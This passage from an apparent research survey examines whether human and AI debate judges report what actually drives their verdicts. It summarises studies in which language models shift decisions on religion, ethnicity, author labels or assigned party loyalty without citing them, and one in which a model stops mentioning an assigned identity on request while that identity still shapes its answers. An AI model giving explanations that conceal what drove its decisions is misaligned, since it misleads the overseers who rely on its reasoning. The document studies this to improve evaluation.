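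When people rate items separately, their ratings tend to bunch near the top of the scale. Chen and colleagues analyzed a survey in which 1,396 AI users rated the importance of seven qualities of AI responses from 0 to 100. Four qualities averaged above 80, and 33 people gave all seven the same rating. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted each person's average from their ratings, leaving how far each rating was above or below that average.

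Dividing 100 points among factors forces a judge to weigh them against each other, but the result depends on how the researcher lists them. Tom might give 20 points to his party if the only other item is "the arguments." If the researcher splits the arguments into evidence, logic, replies and clarity, Tom has four respectable items to give points to and will probably give his party fewer, even though nothing about the verdict has changed.

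The question about voting differently comes closest to the causal question. But a judge who found the case against the cap overwhelming can truthfully answer no, even if the party's position influenced them enough to have changed their vote in a closer debate.

Ratings, points and ranks also don't show which way a factor pushed a judge. Maria, who reads her own party's arguments with extra suspicion, could truthfully report that the party mattered a lot to her. A researcher who took this as a sign of loyalty would get the direction wrong, so judges need a separate question about which way each factor pushed them.

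How researchers ask people to state their weights may matter less than one would expect. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, tabulates a 1975 experiment in which Cook and Stewart tried seven ways of asking people how they had weighed facts about applicants. For financial aid, where each applicant came with three facts, the stated weights accounted for 72% to 76% of the variation in people's judgments, depending on the method. For graduate school, with seven facts, the range was 49% to 58%. The tasks also differed in other ways, but a long list of facts probably makes it harder for people to report their weights accurately.

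### Recovering weights from judgments

Researchers use a method called policy capturing to check whether stated weights are right. A person judges many cases that vary in known ways, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the judgments. The researcher then compares these fitted weights with the stated ones.

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, compared stated and inferred weights for two stockbrokers. One broker named the 11 facts he needed, at a minimum, to make a recommendation about a stock, such as its dividend yield and earnings trend. Slovic reduced each fact to two values, such as high or low, and picked 128 of the 2,048 possible combinations so that he could separate the effects of single facts. Each broker spent about ten hours rating the 128 invented companies on a nine-step scale. The effect of yield is then the difference between the average rating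 of the high-yield companies and that of the low-yield ones.

The broker who chose the 11 facts gave an elaborate rationale for each, but only six had a detectable effect of their own on his ratings. Even so, when he later divided 100 points among the facts, his points were very close to the fitted weights. The other broker's points were less accurate.

That result depends on how one measures importance. Slovic also calculated how much of the variation in the ratings each fact explained, which roughly means squaring the effects, so large ones look even larger. Neither broker's points matched this measure well. Slovic preferred the first measure, partly because experts presumably have some insight into their own weighting. This is a reasonable argument about brokers, but a researcher who wants to know whether debate judges have such insight can't assume that they do. The researcher has to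 choose the measure before seeing which one makes the judges' stated weights look more accurate.

Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (1971) reviewed a field that already had several hundred studies. According to Harries, it pointed out that people overestimate the importance of minor factors and underestimate the importance of the few major ones. Stated weights are too even and hardly ever zero. In a 1970 study by Summers and colleagues, 98% of participants said they had used all four available facts, but only 26% had.

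Reilly and Doherty (1992) had students assess 100 possible roommates, each described by six or twelve facts. The average correlation between stated and fitted weights ranged from about 0.4 to about 0.7 across four groups. (Harries gives the highest as 0.92 on a transformed scale, Fisher's z, which equals an ordinary correlation of 0.73.) Students could also pick out their own set of weights from other people's far more often than chance, so they may have known more about their weighting than they could express in points.

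*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* gives less support to that idea. It reports that 32 British family doctors were no better at recognizing the weights they had stated than the weights a statistical model had inferred from their prescriptions.

Harries also had 30 family doctors choose which facts about each patient to uncover before deciding on a drug. The importance ratings they had given matched what they looked at more closely than what influenced their decisions. Debate judges could easily make the same mistake and report what they paid attention to instead of what drove their verdicts. If Tom assigns points according to how much attention he paid to each factor, he will give almost none to his party.

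### A hundred choices between homes

More recent evidence suggests that people have much better self-knowledge than earlier work indicated. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 watched someone else's.

Each of the 723 participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent or two movies. An on-screen table described both options by the same nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, they rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had considered and named the one they had used most.

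The older studies assumed that people weigh every attribute and add up the results. Morris and colleagues instead compared six models of each person's choices, including some in which the person looks at a single attribute or counts several equally. Only 40% of participants weighed every attribute and added up the results, so the older studies may have underestimated people's accuracy.

For each participant, the researchers then correlated the nine stated weights with the nine fitted ones.

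| Choices | Average correlation | Without people who used a single attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Movies | 0.57 | 0.52 |

About half the participants in the home studies decided by one attribute alone, so they could score a perfect 1 just by naming it. The last column excludes them, and the correlations are still high. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44 and nobody guessed above 0.80.

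Participants also estimated their own weights more accurately than observers did, even though each observer saw all 100 of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for working out that person's weights. Observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, against 0.80 and 0.57 for the participants themselves. In Nisbett and Bellows's study, by contrast, observers matched the readers of the job application without seeing the file.

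Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove participants were introspecting, since they might have worked out the answer from general self-knowledge, such as knowing they have always hated small apartments. For someone coding judges' reasons, the accuracy of that knowledge matters more than how the judges got it.

Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured, including how introspective people considered themselves, reliably predicted it. A debate researcher therefore can't use a questionnaire about these traits to select self-aware judges.

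### A factor nobody wants to list

The influence of party loyalty should be harder to report than that of kitchen quality. The home studies put every attribute in a labeled row, while a debate transcript only hints at party through a remark at the end of a speech or a phrase that sounds like the other camp. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes presented less explicitly. Party loyalty is also probably harder to admit than a fondness for big kitchens. Morris and colleagues warn that people may prefer not to know about their social biases, or may know about them and not report them.

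The participants had other advantages. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say they would have to report it. The researchers also dropped about a quarter of their recruits, mostly for signs of inattention or confusion. A developer who needs many verdicts may be less strict.

The correlations would also be a poor guide to how accurately judges report the influence of party, because a correlation across nine weights can be high even when one of them is badly wrong. Suppose a judge's fitted weights for eight substantive factors are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the weight for party is 0.6, tied for third largest. The judge reports the first eight perfectly but gives party a zero. The correlation between stated and fitted weights is still 0.85, about the average in the best of the three studies, so the judge would appear to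 have excellent self-insight despite completely denying party's influence.

A study of debate judges should therefore report the error for party separately, along with its direction. Judges who give party little weight may overstate it by spreading their points too evenly, as in the older studies, while those who give it a lot of weight may understate it out of embarrassment. The average stated weight could then be about right even if almost every judge's was wrong.

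### What people reward in AI responses

Chen and colleagues compared stated priorities with ratings in a setting closer to AI debate, using PRISM data from late 2023. Participants first rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, then held a median of six conversations each. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses from 21 models.

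The researchers compared responses to the same message, so differences between topics or between generous and strict raters couldn't affect the results. Of the 12 text features they measured, length had the strongest association with the scores, though the survey didn't cover it. Responses one standard deviation longer than average scored 5.56 points higher, with the other features held equal. Relevance to the message came second at 3.69 points.

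Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, and they will sometimes have been right, so this result doesn't show that people reward padding. But a researcher who had only the survey would not have known to examine response length, because a structured questionnaire can only measure the influences its author thought of.

Whether people's stated priorities matched their scores depended on how the researchers measured the qualities. One method used features of the text, such as how varied the vocabulary was for creativity, and counts of numbers and capitalized words for factuality. On average, people who said a quality mattered more to them gave no detectably greater weight to its text measure. The other method used other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response. People who gave creativity high priority gave relatively higher scores to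 models that others found creative, and the same pattern held on average across the seven qualities. The pattern disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality.

A poor match between stated and fitted weights can result from a flawed measure. Counting capitalized words is a crude way to detect facts, and a person who sincerely values facts may not favor responses with more of them. Comparing stated weights with other people's perceptions is also weak, because those perceptions reflect a model's general reputation rather than the response the participant saw.

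Anyone who fits weights to debate verdicts will face this problem when measuring "argument strength." Counting how many points each side answered would be as crude as counting capitals. Asking the judges how strong the arguments were would be worse. In PRISM, the reasons people gave for preferring a response closely followed their perception of it and were only weakly related to the measured features of the text. A regression on Tom's ratings would attribute his party's influence to the argument about landlords. It would be better to have people from both parties rate the arguments after the researcher has removed every mention of a party.

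The researchers learned more about how people weighted length from written comments than from the survey. In their feedback, some participants asked for shorter answers and others for longer ones. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. How participants prioritized the surveyed qualities relative to one another added no detectable information about how they weighted length. The rules for finding these requests missed most of the indirect ones, so the comments may contain more information than the study extracted.

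This suggests asking debate judges about concrete things. "How much did party matter?" is as abstract as "How much do you value creativity?" A researcher could instead ask, "When the second debater mentioned that your party opposes the cap, did that make the case against it more convincing, less convincing or neither?" It is unknown whether this works for party, because judges may want to conceal its influence, whereas people have no reason to conceal that they like short answers.

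### Five points for the party

Suppose Tom judges several hundred debates. In each one, the researcher assigns his party's support to one side at random, and raters who saw no party names have decided which side argued better. For the first debater, "argument" is +1 if that debater argued better and −1 otherwise, and "party" is +1 if Tom's party supports that debater's answer and −1 if it supports the other. A logistic regression on his votes gives

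log-odds of voting for the first debater = 1.2 × argument + 0.8 × party.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that he votes for the first debater to the chance that he doesn't, so zero means an even chance. The two weights are comparable because both factors are on the same scale. Party's share of the total weight is 0.8 / (1.2 + 0.8), or 40%.

When asked to divide 100 points between the arguments and his party, Tom gives the arguments 95 and his party 5. We can see what this claim would mean for his votes by keeping the total weight at 2 and dividing it in the same proportion, which gives the arguments a weight of 1.9 and his party 0.1.

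| Situation | Votes for the better argument, fitted weights | Votes for the better argument, Tom's stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| His party supports the better-argued side | 88% | 88% |
| His party supports the other side | 60% | 86% |

The two accounts of Tom predict different verdicts only when his party backs the weaker argument. In those debates, his own account implies that he would choose the better argument 86% of the time, but he does so only 60% of the time.

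The 40% figure is less certain than the table because it depends on how the researcher measures importance. If the researcher squared the weights, as in the second measure in the stockbroker study, party's share would be 0.64 / (1.44 + 0.64), or 31%. The share can also be calculated from the votes. Switching the party's side changes Tom's chance of voting for a debater by 28 percentage points, and switching which side argued better changes it by 48, which makes party's share 37%. All three figures are far from the 5 Tom gave, so the conclusion holds here. If he had said 30, whether he was right would depend on the measure.

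The share also depends on the debates. If the two debaters are nearly equal in skill, the better argument will be only slightly better, its fitted weight will shrink, and party's share will grow even though Tom's loyalty hasn't changed. In PRISM, the weight on length was higher in conversations about controversial topics than in other conversations. A judge's weights for rent control may not hold for zoning or physics.

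Randomly assigning the party's position also matters. If the researcher used the positions that parties really hold, the regression would attribute the effect of Ruth's principle about property to party, and her honest answer of 5 points would look like denial.

### Why a few debates per judge are not enough

Most AI debate studies collect too few verdicts from each person to infer that person's weights from them. Rahman and colleagues had about nine sessions per judge, and Liu and colleagues had a single debate.

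Suppose Tom judges only six debates and his party backs the weaker case in three of them. With the fitted weights above, he has a 21% chance of choosing the better argument all three times and looking impartial, and a 6% chance of choosing his party all three times and looking purely partisan. A judge who really had the weights Tom claims would have a 63% chance of choosing the better argument all three times, so three votes are too few to tell the two judges apart.

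The standard error of the party weight shrinks slowly as debates are added. For the weights in this example, with party and argument quality balanced against each other, it is about 2.6/√n, where n is the number of debates.

| Debates judged | Approximate 95% interval for a true party weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 20 | −0.3 to 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| 400 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

With 20 debates, the data are consistent with party having no influence and with it having more influence than the arguments. With 100, the researcher can only just reject Tom's claim, which amounts to a weight of 0.1. This is also an easy case because it has only two factors. In simulations, Morris and colleagues needed about 100 choices per person to measure nine weights accurately. Their participants could make each choice in seconds, but at ten minutes per debate, a judge would need almost 17 hours for 100 debates.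 An AI judge could get through them quickly, but few people would finish them all, and those who did might get bored or start to guess what the researcher was varying.

Chen and colleagues split each PRISM participant's short conversation history into two random halves and estimated the person's weights separately from each. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02, so a person's weights in one half barely predicted their weights in the other. The low correlation is compatible with stable preferences. In a statistical model of the whole group, participants differed consistently in how they weighted length and several other features. Simulations with differences of that size produced correlations just as low, because three conversations are too few to measure one person's weights reliably.

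The reasons people reported were much more consistent between the two halves, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.76. A judge who cites argument quality in all six debates will seem to have a clear and stable policy, but those debates can't show whether the judge's votes followed it.

Researchers can still learn something by pooling judges. If 200 judges each read six debates, the 1,200 votes give the average party weight to within about ±0.15, or somewhat worse because judges differ. Researchers can then split the judges by whether they gave party many points or few, and estimate the party weight in each half. If the first half is more partisan, the points contain some information, even if they understate party's influence across the board. With 600 votes in each half, the margin of error for the difference is at least ±0.3, so the study would detect a large gap but could easily miss a small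 one.

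## What AI judges leave out of their stated reasoning

Many debate experiments use a language model as the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, for example, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the only judge of their debates on moral and other subjective questions. If an AI judge writes out its reasoning, coders can sort the text with the codebook they use for people. When researchers train debaters on the judge's verdicts, the judge's habits matter whether or not people share them.

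Unlike a person, a language model can judge the same debate repeatedly with no memory of earlier sessions. Suppose an AI judge reads the rent-control debate 100 times with the Civic Party against the cap and 100 times with the party in favor. It votes against the cap in 90 of the first 100 runs and 60 of the second. The party effect is then 30 percentage points for this judge and this debate, and a researcher can check whether any of the 200 explanations mentions the party.

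### Flipped decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for influences that models don't cite. They tried it on seven models making yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, loan applications and university admissions.

To start the search, a language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion or how formally they write. Another model rewrites each application in two versions that differ in one factor. A third checks whether anything else important has changed, which led to the removal of 42% of the proposed factors. Longer résumés, for instance, also listed more achievements, so a model could have had a good reason to prefer them.

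The model under test then decides on both versions of each application, explaining its reasoning. Pairs that get the same decision twice provide no evidence of influence, so the researchers look at the pairs in which the decision flipped. Some of these flip by chance, because the researchers let the model's answers vary a little from run to run. But if the factor has no effect, chance should flip about as many decisions one way as the other. McNemar's test checks this. If b decisions flip in favor of applicants with the factor and c flip against them, the test calculates

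(b − c)² / (b + c).

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Arcuschin and colleagues required a much higher value, because testing dozens of factors at the 5% level would produce false positives.

Another model reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision flipped and decides whether it cites the factor as a justification. Just repeating a fact from the application doesn't count. A model has an "unverbalized bias" if its decisions flip significantly more often in one direction and its reasoning cites the factor in at most 30% of the flipped pairs. "Bias" here means any systematic effect, fair or unfair.

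In one example, two versions of a loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It explained the rejection by saying that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and the approval by saying that their creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. It did not cite religion in either case. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed.

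### What the 30% threshold guarantees

A difference of 3.7 points over 2,500 applications is about 92 extra approvals. The published p-value implies that roughly 350 pairs flipped, about 221 in favor of the minority applicant and 129 against. Many of these flips were therefore probably due to chance, and a researcher who picked one flipped pair couldn't be confident that religion had caused the flip. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version once, so to find out, the researcher would have to run both versions of that application many times, as in the rent-control example.

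The model cited religion in about 43 of the 350 pairs. Even if all 43 flipped in favor of the minority applicant, at least 49 of the 92 extra approvals came from pairs whose reasoning didn't cite religion. The 30% threshold alone wouldn't have guaranteed this. Thirty percent of 350 is 105, so a factor could count as unverbalized even if the model cited it in every pair that produced an extra approval. In practice this may not matter much, since the reported citation rates tended to be high or low, with few near the threshold.

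The evidence on ethnicity is stronger. Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority applicants 6 points more often and cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of flipped pairs. One applicant was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model labeled the income implausible for a janitor and flagged possible fraud. When it described him as African American, the model labeled the income strong. A coder would file both explanations under evidence, and either could seem careful on its own, so the problem is visible only to someone who reads them together.

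### Most factors were openly cited

Across the seven models, the search found 52 unverbalized biases, with effects averaging 3.4 points and ranging from 1.5 to 6. All the gender effects favored women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favored minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. A few effects involved other things, such as speaking Spanish or writing formally. The 52 include near-duplicates because the search tested gender and race in several ways.

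The appendix gives a full breakdown for six of the models, covering 1,926 combinations of a model and a factor:

| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| The model often cited the factor in ordinary decisions | 875 (45%) |
| The model often cited it in flipped pairs | 679 (35%) |
| No significant effect | 323 (17%) |
| Unverbalized bias | 49 (3%) |

So the models cited most of the factors in their stated reasoning. But any loan officer would mention many of these, such as credit scores. The researchers also dropped the 875 factors in the first row without testing whether they had any effect. And a model that cites a factor in 40% of flipped pairs still omits it in the other 60%.

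The effects are small partly because the search drops influences that a model mentions, and a model is more likely to mention large ones. In one hiring test, good English raised approval by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its responses. In loan decisions, the same factor had effects of 2 to 5 points on three models, which rarely cited it. A judge may therefore cite a factor in one kind of debate but omit it in another.

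Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics much more often than the other models. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes wrote that an applicant's background was "noted but irrelevant". Arcuschin and colleagues count dismissing a factor as citing it, but elsewhere they treat remarks like Grok's as false alarms. Anyone coding an AI judge's reasoning should give dismissals their own code. A judge that calls the Civic Party's position irrelevant but changes its vote whenever that position changes has denied the influence, which is worse than leaving it out.

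The automated check for citations matched the human verdict on 84 of 100 samples. As a further test, the researchers planted 40 secret biases and 40 open ones in a model through its instructions. The search found 34 of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones.

### A party loyalty that the model hides on request

In a smaller test, Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, and asked whether it agreed with statements from a political questionnaire. With that instruction alone, it cited its assigned identity in 67% of cases when answering as a Democrat and 18% when answering as a Republican.

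The researchers then added an instruction never to mention the identity, and the citations fell to zero. The identity still changed the answers. The model agreed with 14.5 percentage points more of the statements as a Democrat, and 23.4 points more as a Republican, than it did with no assigned identity.

Debate researchers sometimes assign beliefs to AI judges too, as Carro and colleagues did in their study of false beliefs, and ask for an explanation before the verdict. If they also tell the judge to keep its reasoning neutral, it may stop mentioning a loyalty that still affects its verdicts. The coded reasons would then look less biased, even though the verdicts stayed the same.

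### Labels on two competing answers

Choosing between two answers is closer to judging a debate than approving a loan is. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had two models choose between pairs of answers with invented labels, such as "written by a human expert". The labels shifted the models' verdicts, but the models' explanations never mentioned the labels.

A later, larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six models on 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. It gave the two items in each pair different labels, then swapped the labels and ran the judge again. The table gives some of the results. The shift is the change in how often the judge chose the first item when the labels were swapped.

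| Labels | Judge and task | Shift, in points | Explanations citing the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | GPT-4o, questions | 30 | 0% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 71 | 0% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Qwen3, questions | 32 | 57% |
| Human or AI author | Gemma 3, stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3, stories | 74 | 13% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3, questions | 3 | 46% |

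The calculation used for the federal judges' silence also works here. The education labels shifted Qwen3's verdicts by 74 points, and 13% of its explanations cite the label. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves at least 61 verdicts in 100 that the label swayed without being cited. For the dates, the same subtraction gives a negative number, so the figures can't show whether the dates swayed any of Qwen3's verdicts without being cited.

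Qwen3 cited the author's race in nearly half its explanations of verdicts on the factual questions, yet swapping the race labels hardly changed the verdict totals. Counting mentions on these questions would suggest that race affected Qwen3's verdicts almost as much as the dates did, but swapping the dates had about ten times the effect. The small shift from swapping race labels doesn't quite prove that race had no effect, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. These judges ran without random variation, so the researchers could have counted every flip instead of reporting the net change.

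The instructions made the judge unlikely to mention an answer's author, because they asked it to consider correctness and clarity and to explain briefly why the chosen answer was better. They also required the verdict before the reason. A language model writes its output in order, so a judge that followed this layout had already chosen when it began to explain. In the study of loans and job applicants, by contrast, the researchers examined reasoning that could have shaped the decision.

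Some of the labels were also arguably relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, so a judge that prefers the newer one is using evidence, though it should say that the date influenced its verdict.

### Arguments from political groups

These studies labeled authors but didn't vary which political group made an argument. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) summarizes a preregistered study that did, in which several AI systems gave 2,976 ratings of six short policy arguments, each in a separate session. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument at 0.359 out of 1 when attributed to the antiwar group CODEPINK and 0.639 when attributed to College Republicans. It rated a civil-rights argument at 0.742 and 0.721 when attributed to the same two groups, respectively.

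A simple preference for Republicans would have raised the ratings of both arguments. Loi explains the result by saying that the model marks down arguments that seem out of character for their source, although the study didn't isolate this from other differences between the groups. An AI judge with this habit could penalize the Civic Party for opposing the rent cap if the judge expected the party to support one. Group identity would then influence the judge without any loyalty to a group, and a codebook that covers only judges siding with their own group would miss this.

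The written evaluations sometimes cited the argument's source. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4 scored an argument for Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing 0.65 with no source and 0.60 when it was attributed to a leader of the Social Democrats, noting that the argument didn't fit the party's usual position. In another conversation, the score for an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal strictness. Its stated reason was that the case must be strong to have changed Lindner's mind. In these conversations the model received the same argument under one name after another, which may have drawn its attention to the names.

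Loi thinks considering the source of an argument can be legitimate, since it is informative when people argue against their own side. He objects that the model followed no consistent rule. In one conversation it wrote that an argument's strength shouldn't depend on who makes it, and in another that the source is important. He also warns that an explanation may not describe how the model arrived at its score, even if it names the source.

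### Asking a model for its weights

The studies of loans and labels recorded which factors models mentioned without being asked about them. A model might still answer correctly when asked directly about a factor. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each choosing between two items of one kind, such as condos or refrigerators. Random weights set how much each character cared about five attributes, so a character might dislike high ceilings. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of the characters' choices without showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights each model used from new choices it made and, in separate sessions, asked the model to state them.

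The stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Models without the training couldn't guess the weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. The researchers then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, which raised the correlations to about 0.75. The models also got better at reporting weights that the researchers hadn't given them, and GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. These figures approach the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes.

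Asking an AI judge to rate the influence of party may therefore be useful, even if its explanations never mention party. But nothing in the training of these models discouraged them from admitting a preference for low ceilings. A model that has learned to present itself as politically neutral might report that preference accurately but not its party loyalty.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results don't establish introspection. They accept that Plunkett and colleagues ruled out guessing from the question, but a model might still have stored a general fact about its preferences during training without being able to observe itself making a choice. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility too. The distinction matters to a debate researcher who is asking about one verdict. A judge could use a stored fact such as "I tend to favor the Civic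 Party" to describe its usual behavior, but not to determine whether the party decided this debate.

Singh and colleagues also reexamined two other kinds of evidence for introspection. One was that models had predicted labels that researchers derived from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted the labels as well or better, much as Nisbett and Wilson's observers matched the readers of the job application.

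A model can act on a preference without being able to report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with invented characters on the Qwen3 family of models and followed the largest one through training. Early on, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained it to report anything. The smaller models learned to choose equally well but never learned to report accurately.

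Atkinson and colleagues then estimated which components inside the models mattered for making a choice and which for reporting the preference, and measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. A test like this could help identify trustworthy reports when there are too few verdicts to check them against. So far it has worked on 32 pairs of models that the researchers had selected for a clear contrast.

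A frank explanation isn't a sign of good judgment either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing, then had to explain their reasoning after being told the correct answer. DeepSeek V4 used words such as "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions, far more than any other model, but it was also the least accurate and most confident of the six. The kind of explanation expected was clear from the question, as it was for the human judges who explained their errors on a form after seeing the answer.

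### From AI judges to people

None of these figures estimates how often people leave out their reasons. Models and people can leave an influence unstated for different reasons. A person may be ashamed of voting with the party, while a model may have learned from its training which explanations get good ratings. The influences can differ too. The hiring models favored applicants with Black-sounding names, whereas the employers in the résumé experiment that Irving and Askell describe responded more often to those with white-sounding names.

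People may also be easier to sway than AI judges. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that labels describing a comment's source biased people's judgments of its logic more than they biased language models' judgments. The human participants rated 32 comments on news headlines under randomly assigned source labels. The labels distinguished human from AI-assisted writing, not party, but the result is a reason not to assume that a small party effect in an AI judge means a small one in human judges.

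AI judges are more useful for preparing a study of people. A researcher could run hundreds of versions of the rent-control debate past several models, find out which mentions of the party flip the most verdicts, and test only those on human judges. The whole search for unverbalized biases cost about $5,000 in model fees. The researcher could also give coders pairs of explanations from flipped verdicts and see whether they can tell which version of the debate each one came from. If coders can't do this with both explanations side by side, they are unlikely to do it with a single explanation from Tom.

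The detective-story study used models this way to select its manipulated debates. But the researchers didn't test the rejected debates on people, so we don't know whether the models picked the ones that work best on human judges.
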